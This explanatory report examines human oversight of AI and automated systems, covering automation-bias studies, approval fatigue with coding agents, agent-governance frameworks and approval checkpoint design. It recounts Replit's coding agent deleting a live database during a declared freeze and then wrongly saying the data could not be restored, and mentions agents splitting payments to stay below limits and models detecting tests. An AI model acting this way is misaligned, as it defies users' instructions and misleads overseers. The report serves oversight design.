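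The same reviewer's flags are more reliable when the system makes more errors. If 100 of the 1,000 results were wrong, she would catch 80 and wrongly flag 45, so 64% of her flags would be right. Michigan's automatic fraud findings were wrong so often that almost any doubt about them would have been justified. As a system improves, its reviewers see fewer errors and have less reason to trust their own suspicions.

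### What researchers had found by 2024

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared 41 policies that prescribed human oversight with research on people's ability to provide it. He concluded that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security about faulty tools. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence for their form of oversight before adopting an algorithm. Because Green relied on existing research and did not observe officials working under the 41 policies, his comparison is a good reason to test each arrangement but doesn't measure how well any of them works.

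In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between options, as most reviewers do. Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI at the task, and made them worse when the AI was better. Someone who is worse than the AI at a task is probably also worse at recognising its mistakes.

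### Doctors and wrong advice

Many of the newer experiments come from medicine, where there is often a right answer to compare with. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads to two kinds of error there. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a loan officer refuses a borrower because the software misread the borrower's income. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, such as when a clerk pays an invoice twice because it wasn't marked as a duplicate.

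Limited attention may explain much of this, because a person with several things to watch looks less often at the one that seems to be going well. Parasuraman and Manzey took that view in a 2010 review, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

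| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and a hospital would probably not keep a real product that was wrong 12 times in 40. The figures measure the effect of wrong advice on readers, but not how often they receive it.

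Other studies found smaller effects. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. Their confidence did not vary with the software's accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect advice lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students.

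Advice like this can help on average, but a reviewer is there for the cases in which the advice is wrong, and average accuracy is a poor measure of how reviewers handle those. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to examine those cases separately. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time.

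The same counts can also measure how well the physicians reviewed the AI. They ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right. Roughly two out of three of these departures from the AI were therefore mistakes, much as with the imaginary reviewer above. These were exam-style questions without patients, and a doctor who can examine someone's skin may have better grounds for disagreeing.

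The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they saw some. The numbers are small, and the cause is unclear. A convincing source may have changed a physician's mind, or a physician who was already wavering may have read the source generously.

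In some settings, AI advice leads reviewers into more errors than it corrects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with a threshold at 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Harmful switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but the estimates appeared to stray further from the true value.

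### Recruiters and bankers

Regulators often hope that a person will stop a discriminatory system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in a summer 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

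The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a small loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" models did not. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one kind of model or with none, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers told those who received the generic advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

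The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women. With the fair AI, they no longer did, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against both women and Italians. The warning evidently did not stop the bias from affecting their decisions.

Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow a machine algorithm aversion. The professionals relied on the AI too little to benefit from its accuracy, but their decisions still passed on its bias.

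Recruiters might be more careful in real hiring, since only a few euros were at stake in the study and nobody had to justify a choice to a rejected applicant. Interviews with 13 of the professionals give some reason to doubt this, because they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

In a University of Washington study, people picked three of five candidates to interview, with AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices followed the suggestions, as the title of HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* indicates. One countermeasure reduced the bias by 13%.

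Officials may also trust a system selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which found that front-line officials trusted AI recommendations when they confirmed the officials' own professional judgement. A caseworker who wrongly suspects a claimant of fraud would then readily accept the same mistake from the software.

### Approval fatigue

Programmers who use AI agents may receive dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, and the software records their answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's programming agent accepted 93% of requests. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

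A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, since most of the commands may have been safe. To test whether users were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

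Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five out of six fresh testers approved the command. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have cared because the code was not theirs and nothing they valued could break. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was introducing an automatic check to replace most of the requests. People working on their own projects might do better, but a control that depends on them reading every command would probably still be unreliable.

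The wording of a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, users could not tell from the request what approval would do. For instance, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine whatever the script contains.

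*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust in the agent. A company that sees a user approve the same kind of action 200 times may misread the record as trust and stop asking for approval. The agent then has permanent permission to take actions that the user may not have been checking.

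### Loss of skill

An alert reviewer can still lack the knowledge to judge the work. The most direct evidence that this knowledge fades with the use of AI comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study of doctors who had started to use AI that points out suspicious tissue. When they worked without it, they found an adenoma in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

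In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without. But a tool can improve a doctor's work while she has it and still weaken her work when it fails. The gain may be worth the loss for a hospital that never switches the AI off, but it is less so if the doctor is also supposed to take over when the system breaks down or notice what it misses.

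In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must step in when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this concern to people who supervise AI agents, summarising it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, know what it has already done and understand the field well enough to spot a bad step. If the agent does all the work, the overseer gets little practice in any of these.

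They also argue that the problem could get worse over time, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If tired overseers approve confident summaries without reading them, their approval will reward that style, and later systems may produce more of it. Overseers would then have even less to alert them to errors.

Some steps of this argument are better supported than others. There is evidence from several fields that people rely too much on automated advice and lose practice. Some experienced programmers report feeling remote from code they have to review, and there are early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, and the paper does not follow overseers of agents over time. The training loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".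 They label the work a position paper, and its claim that current agent design harms oversight is a judgement based on these studies.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and needs the user's authorisation for each step. That is a real difference, but it does not show that people cannot learn. A programmer who has seen an agent delete the wrong files may become quite good at noticing when it is about to do so again.

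### When review helps

Some reviewers catch errors. At Citigroup, a third employee noticed the $81 trillion credit that two others had missed. The physicians in the dermatology study usually resisted a wrong answer when they found no support for it in the AI's sources. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied credit lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases, though its evidence is a case study, not a count of good and bad loans.

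In the first two examples, a reviewer could check the result without redoing all the work. An absurd dollar amount is obvious at a glance, and a reviewer can look in a source to see whether it contains the claim. But a radiologist who doubts a suggestion about a mammogram can only look at the same image again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review on medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify. So an organisation that wants better reviews can start by making checking easier, for example by showing the supplier's invoice next to the account number that the software extracted.

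A reviewer may also have facts that the system never received, such as a loan applicant's letter about a hospital stay. Experiments that give the person and the AI the same material leave out this advantage, so they may make human review look weaker than it can be.

### Which remedies have measured effects

According to *Trusting the Tool*, research has found that reviewers over-rely on AI less when they record their own view before seeing the AI's. This only partly protects against error. Participants in the dermatology, tissue and X-ray studies all gave their own answer first, and wrong advice still changed some of their minds. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Judging first also takes time. The benefits officer with 90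 seconds per file could not assess 300 claims from scratch, but she could assess a random 20.

Explanations, warnings and training have mixed results at best. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when they make an answer easier to verify than to work out alone. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

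Physicians who had learned about AI's weaknesses still did worse when a language model gave them wrong advice in the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Those with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those who received errors scored 14 points lower, though all could ignore the advice. These figures come from a newsletter by Patel, which is a weak source, but the result fits the other studies.

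An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known mistakes and counting how many they find. Anthropic used this method to discover that its testers approved most dangerous commands. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. If the imaginary system added 40 planted errors to its 1,000 results, the reviewer would catch 40 of 50 wrong results and still flag about 50 right ones, so 44% of her flags would be justified instead of 14%. These figures are calculated, not observed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, and suggest a break or retraining for reviewers who miss them, but do not test this. The planted errors must never take effect, as Knight Capital learned when test data entered its live trading in 2011.

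The evidence that fewer requests would help reviewers catch errors is indirect. Anthropic's testers did worse as requests accumulated, and its users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents but only 3% of individual requests. People may read plans more carefully because they see fewer of them, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. Fewer requests would at best have brought the tired testers back to the fresh testers' rate of 17%.

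Anthropic's larger gain came from software that checks each command. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test, and the testers caught only 6 of those it let through. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and Anthropic warned that the software was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The software was compared with people who approve by habit, and a careful reviewer might do better.

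**Rotation and breaks.** Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, limiting sessions and having them regularly work without AI, but present no measurements of how these steps affect the review of AI agents. The decline over a session makes it plausible that breaks would help, but nobody in Anthropic's test took one and returned, so it is unknown how much attention a break would restore. Practice without AI makes sense if the colonoscopy result is right, although that study measured the loss of skill, not its recovery.

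Two independent reviewers like the hypothetical one would catch 9.6 of the 10 errors on average if a flag from either were enough to hold back a result. They would also flag about 97 correct results, so only 9% of the results held back would contain errors. If both had to flag a result, 72% of the results held back would contain errors, but the pair would catch only 6.4 errors. An organisation has to choose between fewer missed errors and fewer false alarms. A second reviewer helps less if both see the same misleading suggestion.

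Software can also act as the second reader and check a person's work. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of software that detects collapsed lungs, found that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. It also notes that the least experienced doctors tend to benefit most from correct alerts and to be harmed most by wrong ones.

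These remedies might not reveal the bias in the recruitment experiment, because a recruiter who picks one man over one woman may have a good reason each time. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. An employer could compare how often its recruiters choose men and women with similar qualifications, with and without the software's advice. If a recruiter saw that her choices changed when she had the advice, she would have evidence of the software's influence that she could not get from any single pair of applicants.

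## Choosing which actions must wait for a person

Reviewers may pay less attention as requests accumulate, so a company that requires approval for every action may end up with less control than one that requires it for fifty actions a day. A company therefore has to choose which actions a person must approve.

### Five criteria

| Criterion | What to ask | Should wait | Need not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
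| Stakes | How much could a mistake cost? | Paying £40,000 | Renaming a file |
| Reversibility | Can the organisation undo it alone? | Deleting the only copy of a contract | Moving an internal meeting |
| Legal effect | Does it create, change or end a right or duty? | Accepting a supplier's offer | Drafting a reply to the offer |
| Reach | Will anyone outside receive it or rely on it? | Emailing a customer about a refund | Leaving a note for a colleague |
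| Unusual behaviour | Is it out of character for this agent? | A payroll agent opening customer files | A payroll agent opening payroll files |

These criteria overlap, since legal effect and reach matter partly because they make an action harder to undo. They can also conflict. Moving £1 million between a company's own accounts has high stakes, but the company can move the money back. Cancelling a £9 subscription has a legal effect, but a trivial one. If meeting any one criterion were enough to require approval, the agent would need approval even to cancel the subscription, so an organisation also has to weigh the criteria against each other.

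### Singapore's four triggers

Singapore's guidance for organisations that use AI agents comes from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) first appeared in January, and the authority updated it in May. It recommends human approval for four kinds of action:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may trigger liability.
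- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that the user wants to approve, such as purchases above an amount the user has set.

The third trigger can catch problems that nobody listed in advance, but it misses bad actions that look ordinary. It also stops some good actions, such as a long delivery route that avoids a closed bridge. The second trigger is very broad. A customer service agent may send 2,000 emails a day, most of which only confirm that a message has arrived. An email that promises a refund deserves more attention, because a company may have to honour what its software tells a customer, as Air Canada did.

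In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos sorted actions more finely. Before letting an agent handle the company's internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts once the employee who made the request confirms its proposal. For the next 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent may not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes.

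Dayos's first tier also includes requests for access to systems, which Dayos classes as fully reversible. That seems doubtful, because the company can withdraw access it granted by mistake but can't retrieve a file that someone copied in the meantime. The confirmation doesn't help much either, because an impostor who asks for access will also confirm the request. Dayos would need a separate identity check. A reviewer audits a sample of these cases every two weeks, which is too late to prevent the copying.

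The third tier is stricter than requiring approval. According to the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, had a similar arrangement. It asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. If nobody needs an agent to change security settings, denying it that power has no downside and leaves no request for a tired person to approve.

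### China's three tiers

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies, led by the country's internet regulator, issued a policy on AI agents. It sorts decisions by who may make them, whereas Singapore's list starts with the type of action. Item 6, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for clear boundaries between decisions reserved exclusively for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make autonomously. Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation.

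Item 6 does not assign particular acts to the tiers. Consenting to an operation might belong in the first, paying the hospital's bill in the second, and adding the appointment to a calendar in the third. But irreversible acts cannot sensibly belong in the third tier if users are promised a final say, because a user who learns that her agent has deleted her photographs has no decision left to make.

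The second tier leaves a larger gap. If a user ticks a box authorising "all purchases" on the first day, the agent can buy anything without exceeding its authorisation. Item 6 also protects the user's authority, but the user is often not the person at risk. When a bank uses an agent to assess loans, the bank is the user, and the applicant has no say at any tier. Singapore's first trigger comes closer to protecting the applicant because it depends on the decision, not on who operates the agent.

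Accounts of the policy's legal force differ. Geopolitechs writes that sensitive sectors "will face" filing requirements, testing and product recalls, which sounds like binding regulation. But *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, calls the document "implementation guidelines".

The official text supports the weaker reading. Its title calls it "implementation opinions", a form that Chinese authorities use for policy, and its preamble says that it implements an earlier State Council policy on spreading the use of AI. The internet regulator's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026) also describes it as a measure for carrying out that policy. The passage on filing, testing and recalls tells regulators to impose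 such measures "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so the measures get their force from those other rules. The security section sets no fines of its own.

The Chinese lawyer Wang Xinrui likewise calls it a supporting document and expects legislation to follow, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A company whose agent ignores the three tiers would therefore probably not break the law by that alone, though it might break existing law on, say, payments or personal data. It would still be unwise to ignore its regulators' document. In July, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a more detailed practice guide on deploying agents, which Hong Kong's privacy commissioner used to prepare a checklist (PCPD (2026)).

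### When a review is worth its cost

Neither government says how large a payment has to be before it should wait. A simple calculation gives a first answer. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if it is.
- *r* is the share of the loss that the organisation can recover.
- *d* is the chance that a reviewer catches the error.
- *c* is the cost of one review.

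Without a review, the average loss per action is p × L × (1 − r). A review prevents a share *d* of that loss, so it is worth its cost when

p × L × (1 − r) × d > c.

Suppose a company's agent gets one payment in 200 wrong. The company recovers 40% of the money on average, its reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and each review costs £2 in staff time. Without review, the average loss on a £10,000 payment is £30, and a review saves £18 of it. On a £200 payment, a review saves only 36 pence. A review therefore saves more than it costs only on payments above about £1,111.

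The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Review pays above about |
|---|---|
| None | £1,111 |
| Tired reviewers catch only 20% of errors | £3,333 |
| Reviewers catch 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused | £4,900 |
| The company recovers nothing | £667 |
| A new payee, with 4% of payments wrong | £139 |
| A regular supplier, with 0.1% of payments wrong | £5,556 |

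Most of the criteria fit into the formula. Stakes are *L* and reversibility is *r*. Actions that reach outside the company usually have a lower *r*, because undoing them depends on an outsider giving something back. Unusual behaviour is evidence of a higher *p*, so a first payment of £139 to an unknown account should wait for a person, while a routine £5,000 payment to a regular supplier can go out. A single limit for all payments would either let the first through or hold up the second.

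The formula treats *d* as fixed, although it may depend on how many requests the reviewers receive. Suppose that on an average day 150 payments of £2,000 and 50 payments of £8,000 exceed the limit of £1,111. If 200 requests tire the reviewers until they catch only 20% of errors, the reviews prevent £420 in losses and cost £400. If the company sends them only the 50 large payments and they stay alert enough to catch 60%, the reviews prevent £720 in losses and cost £100. Anthropic's data suggest that sending fewer requests might not be enough to make reviewers that attentive, so the company should measure *d* at both workloads before it moves the limit.

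According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the May update of Singapore's framework recommends monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Few overrides and quick responses could mean that the agent is reliable or that the reviewers are careless, so the company would also have to plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

The £2 cost of a review is also too low if it covers only the reviewer's time. When she holds up a correct payment, a colleague has to recheck it and the supplier waits. If she holds up one correct payment in 20 and each case costs £20 to resolve, the average review costs about £1 more, and the threshold rises to roughly £1,667.

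### Payments that stay below the limit

If only payments above £1,111 need a person's approval, an agent can pay a £10,000 bill in ten instalments of £1,000 without review. This can happen without bad intent, because the supplier may send ten invoices or the agent may have learned that smaller payments go through faster. A fraudster who knows the limit will also stay below it.

Under the formula, a £1,000 instalment isn't worth reviewing on its own, because the review saves £1.80 and costs £2. But a reviewer can settle all ten instalments by checking the account number once, which saves £18 for roughly the same £2. The company therefore also needs a cumulative limit, for example one that stops any payment that would take a payee's total since the last approval above £1,111. The approval request should show all the payments that make up the total, because a reviewer who sees only the second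 of two £600 payments has no reason to object to it.

A limit per payee does not stop an agent from paying 300 different wrong accounts £900 each, or £270,000 in total. So the company also needs a daily limit on total spending, and it has to cover all agents together, since five agents with separate daily limits of £5,000 can spend £25,000 between them. Counting over a moving 30-day period is also safer than counting over a calendar month, which would let an agent with a £1,000 limit pay £1,000 on the 31st and another £1,000 the next morning.

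Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, puts such a ceiling on its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum for the combined bank transfer, equal to total base salaries plus a margin. If salaries were £400,000 and the margin 5%, the agent could not send more than £420,000. The ceiling would not prevent two employees from receiving each other's pay, because the total would be the same. It caps the damage, much as Knight Capital's $2 million limit would have done if the firm had connected it to its trading software.

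An agent can split other actions in the same way. If it needs approval to delete a folder, it may delete the folder's 4,000 files one by one, and if it needs approval for a mass mailing, it may write to each customer separately. The American rule on investment advertising dealt with this problem decades ago by counting everyone who receives a message within 30 days.

Sequences of different actions are harder to count. OpenAI argues in comments to a US standards agency, quoted by Bengio and colleagues, that incidents may come "from the specific order and combination of tool calls". Reading a customer list and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that reads the list and then sends an email may have sent the list to a stranger. A rule for this has to take into account what the agent did earlier. For example, it could require approval for any outside email once the agent has opened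 personal data.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures losses in money, so its result depends on whose losses are counted. A benefits office that wrongly refuses someone £80 for a week saves £80. If it counts the claimant's loss instead, a review still saves only 14 pence on the assumptions above. But £80 may be all she has for food that week, and no sum of money in the formula represents her claim to have a person consider her case.

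Legal duties do not depend on the cost of a review. California's rule on denying medical treatment applies even to a £50 treatment, and the Platform Work Directive's rule on suspending couriers applies even if the platform's software is always right. An organisation should therefore list the actions that the law or its own view of fairness reserves for people, and use the formula only for the rest.

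Averages are also a poor guide to losses that an organisation would not survive. Consider an action with a one in 10 million chance of costing £50 million. With the same recovery and detection rates as before, a review saves £1.80 on average and costs £2, so it isn't worth doing under the formula. A company with £20 million in the bank should review the action anyway. It should also check what evidence supports the one in 10 million estimate.

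### The deletion of a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. By his public account, he had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

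Lemkin had in effect asked for an approval point, but only in the chat, where nothing enforced it. IMDA advises organisations to prefer controls in the system itself, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in a prompt. Lemkin's approval point belonged between the agent and the database. The software that carried out the agent's commands would then have held the deletion for his approval and shown him that it affected live data, how many records it would remove, and when the last backup was made.

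Nobody wanted the agent to delete anything during the freeze, so the system could have refused the command without asking for approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This is a good remedy because it makes most deletions harmless. The agent can wipe test copies without asking, and people can give real attention to the few commands that touch live data.

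The agent's wrong claim about restoring the data matters for the formula too. If the agent supplies the value of *r* and bases it on a backup that doesn't exist, the formula will treat a disastrous deletion as a minor one. People, or ordinary software that checks the backups, should decide in advance which actions count as reversible.

### Autonomy that an agent earns

A company could start with many approval points and remove some as the agent proves reliable. Bengio and colleagues propose this for organisations that build and use agents, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They cite an Amazon Web Services scheme in which an agent starts under mandatory human oversight and automatically loses autonomy when the system detects a security event. Dayos also plans to reconsider its ban on the riskiest requests once safeguards have proved reliable in real use.

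Reducing human review as an agent builds a track record works well for actions that are frequent and do little harm when they go wrong. After 5,000 payments to regular suppliers, a company knows fairly precisely how often its agent makes mistakes, and it can move its reviewers to other work.

It works much less well for rare disasters. If an agent has performed an action *n* times without an error, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. A thousand clean actions therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Putting 3/*n* in place of *p* in the formula gives the number of clean actions a company would need before it could drop a review on this evidence alone:

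n = 3 × L × (1 − r) × d ÷ c.

For a £10,000 payment on the original assumptions, it needs 5,400 payments, which a busy accounts department may reach within a year. For the deletion of a database worth £1 million with no backup, it needs 900,000 deletions, which would take 3,750 years at 20 a month.

The record also has to consist of the same kind of action. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared to be irreversible. An agent with 10,000 error-free calls and a similar mix of work would have performed about 80 irreversible ones, so its error rate on those could still be almost 4%. The other 9,920 calls are evidence only of how well it handles reversible work, such as reading files.

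Even the right kind of record can mislead. While a person approves each action, the company sees only the errors she catches and those someone notices later. If she catches one in five and the rest stay hidden, the agent's error rate looks five times lower than it is. The record also can't show whether the agent resists manipulation if nobody has tried to manipulate it. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent that stores information between sessions and takes in new material may no longer behave as it did when its owner approved it. When the underlying model is replaced with a new version, a person should therefore go back to approving at least some of the actions the agent had been taking alone.

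Simulations can add evidence faster, since an agent can delete 900,000 copies of a database in a test environment. But some models can tell when they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues list as a problem for safety evaluations in general. Simulations also include only the situations their designers thought of.

Making the action less dangerous may be easier than proving that the agent is safe. If the company keeps deleted databases for 30 days and has tested that it can restore 99.9% of their value, the same calculation requires 900 clean deletions instead of 900,000. At 20 a month, the agent could qualify to act without approval in a little under four years.

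## How a system pauses and hands over to a person

A payment above a company's limit waits for a person only if some piece of software holds it back. Suppose an accounts agent is working through 120 invoices, and number 75 is a printing firm's bill for £4,800. The company requires a manager's approval for payments of that size. A sound approval point takes the payment through eight steps:

| Step | With the £4,800 payment |
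|---|---|
| 1. Classify | Ordinary software compares the proposed payment with written rules and finds that it must wait |
| 2. Freeze | It records the payee, account number, amount, invoice number and date |
| 3. Save | It stores the agent's progress: 74 invoices finished, one pending, 45 not started |
| 4. Show | The manager sees the payment, the reason for it, its effect and what she could undo |
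| 5. Decide | She approves, edits, refuses or takes over |
| 6. Limit | Her approval covers this payment, once, until five o'clock |
| 7. Recheck | Just before sending, the software checks that nothing relevant has changed |
| 8. Run | It sends the order once and logs who approved what, when, and how the bank replied |

If the manager does nothing, the payment does not go out.

### Inside the eight steps

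Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, break the classification into three checks in a fixed order. The software first applies rules that forbid an action, then rules that allow one, and sends anything left over to a person. Suppose a company allows payments under £100 to regular suppliers, but yesterday it blocked one of them over a dispute. If the software applied the allowing rule first, it would pay that supplier £30 despite the block. The third check ensures that a person sees any action the rules don't cover because nobody anticipated it.

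*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to company software, describes how to freeze and save a request. The system stores the complete request, including the supplier record it matched to the name on the invoice. It notifies the agent that an approval is pending and roughly how long it may take, so the agent can process other invoices in the meantime. If the manager refuses, the agent receives her reasons. If the reason is "wrong account number", the agent should look for the right one, and if it is "we never ordered this", the agent should drop the payment.

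The payment details shown to the manager should come from the payment order itself. An agent might sincerely describe its request as "pay the printer's June invoice" even though the payment is wrong. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a confirmation for agents that operate a web browser. The software reads the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit and shows whether they came from the user's instruction or from a web page. It displays this information in a part of the browser that web pages cannot alter. The agent's reasons are still useful to the manager if the screen presents them as the agent's.

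If she edits the payment, the software should treat it as a new one and classify it again from step 1. Otherwise she could change £4,800 to £60,000 on a screen meant for small payments and exceed her own authority.

The time limit keeps the system from acting on outdated decisions. An approval to pay an invoice might reasonably last until the end of the day, but an approval to restart a server should expire in minutes. When a request is about to expire, the system can remind the manager or ask her deputy. If neither answers, the printer is paid late, so a company that wants to pay on time needs a deputy with the same authority.

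Running the action only once can be difficult. Suppose the software sends the order and the connection drops before the bank replies. If the software sends the order again, the printer may receive £9,600. If it assumes the first order arrived, the printer may receive nothing. The usual solution is to give each order a unique reference, so that the bank can recognise a repeat, and to ask the bank what happened before trying again.

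### When £4,800 becomes £48,000

Suppose the manager compares the request with the invoice at 10:40 and approves £4,800. At 10:41 the agent reads a second scan of the same invoice, misses the decimal point in "4800.0" and changes the payment to £48,000. At 10:42, just before sending, the software compares the order with the frozen record and finds that the amounts differ. It holds the payment and sends the manager a new request showing both figures.

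The agent needs a new approval to pay £48,000. The manager agreed to pay this invoice after checking only that £4,800 matched the paper, and nobody has checked the new amount. With the error and recovery rates assumed in the previous section, reviewing a £4,800 payment prevents an average loss of £8.64, and reviewing a £48,000 payment prevents £86.40. The second figure is probably too low, because an amount that changes after approval is more likely to be wrong than one that doesn't. The manager may also have authority to approve only up to £10,000, in which case the new request should go to the finance director.

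A fall from £4,800 to £4,750 should also trigger a new approval request, since the software can't distinguish a discount from a misreading. If small differences are normal, such as when the invoice is in dollars, the manager can approve a range in advance. Her screen should then show "up to £4,848", because that is what she is agreeing to.

There are two ways to make sure the approved payment is the one that goes out. *Agent-First Tool API* proposes that the system carry out the stored copy, so nothing the agent does after 10:40 can alter the amount. Irshad and colleagues instead have the software read the action again just before it runs, and require it to match what the user approved. This suits a web page, whose contents may change between the approval and the click. Dynamic linking does something similar between a customer and her bank.

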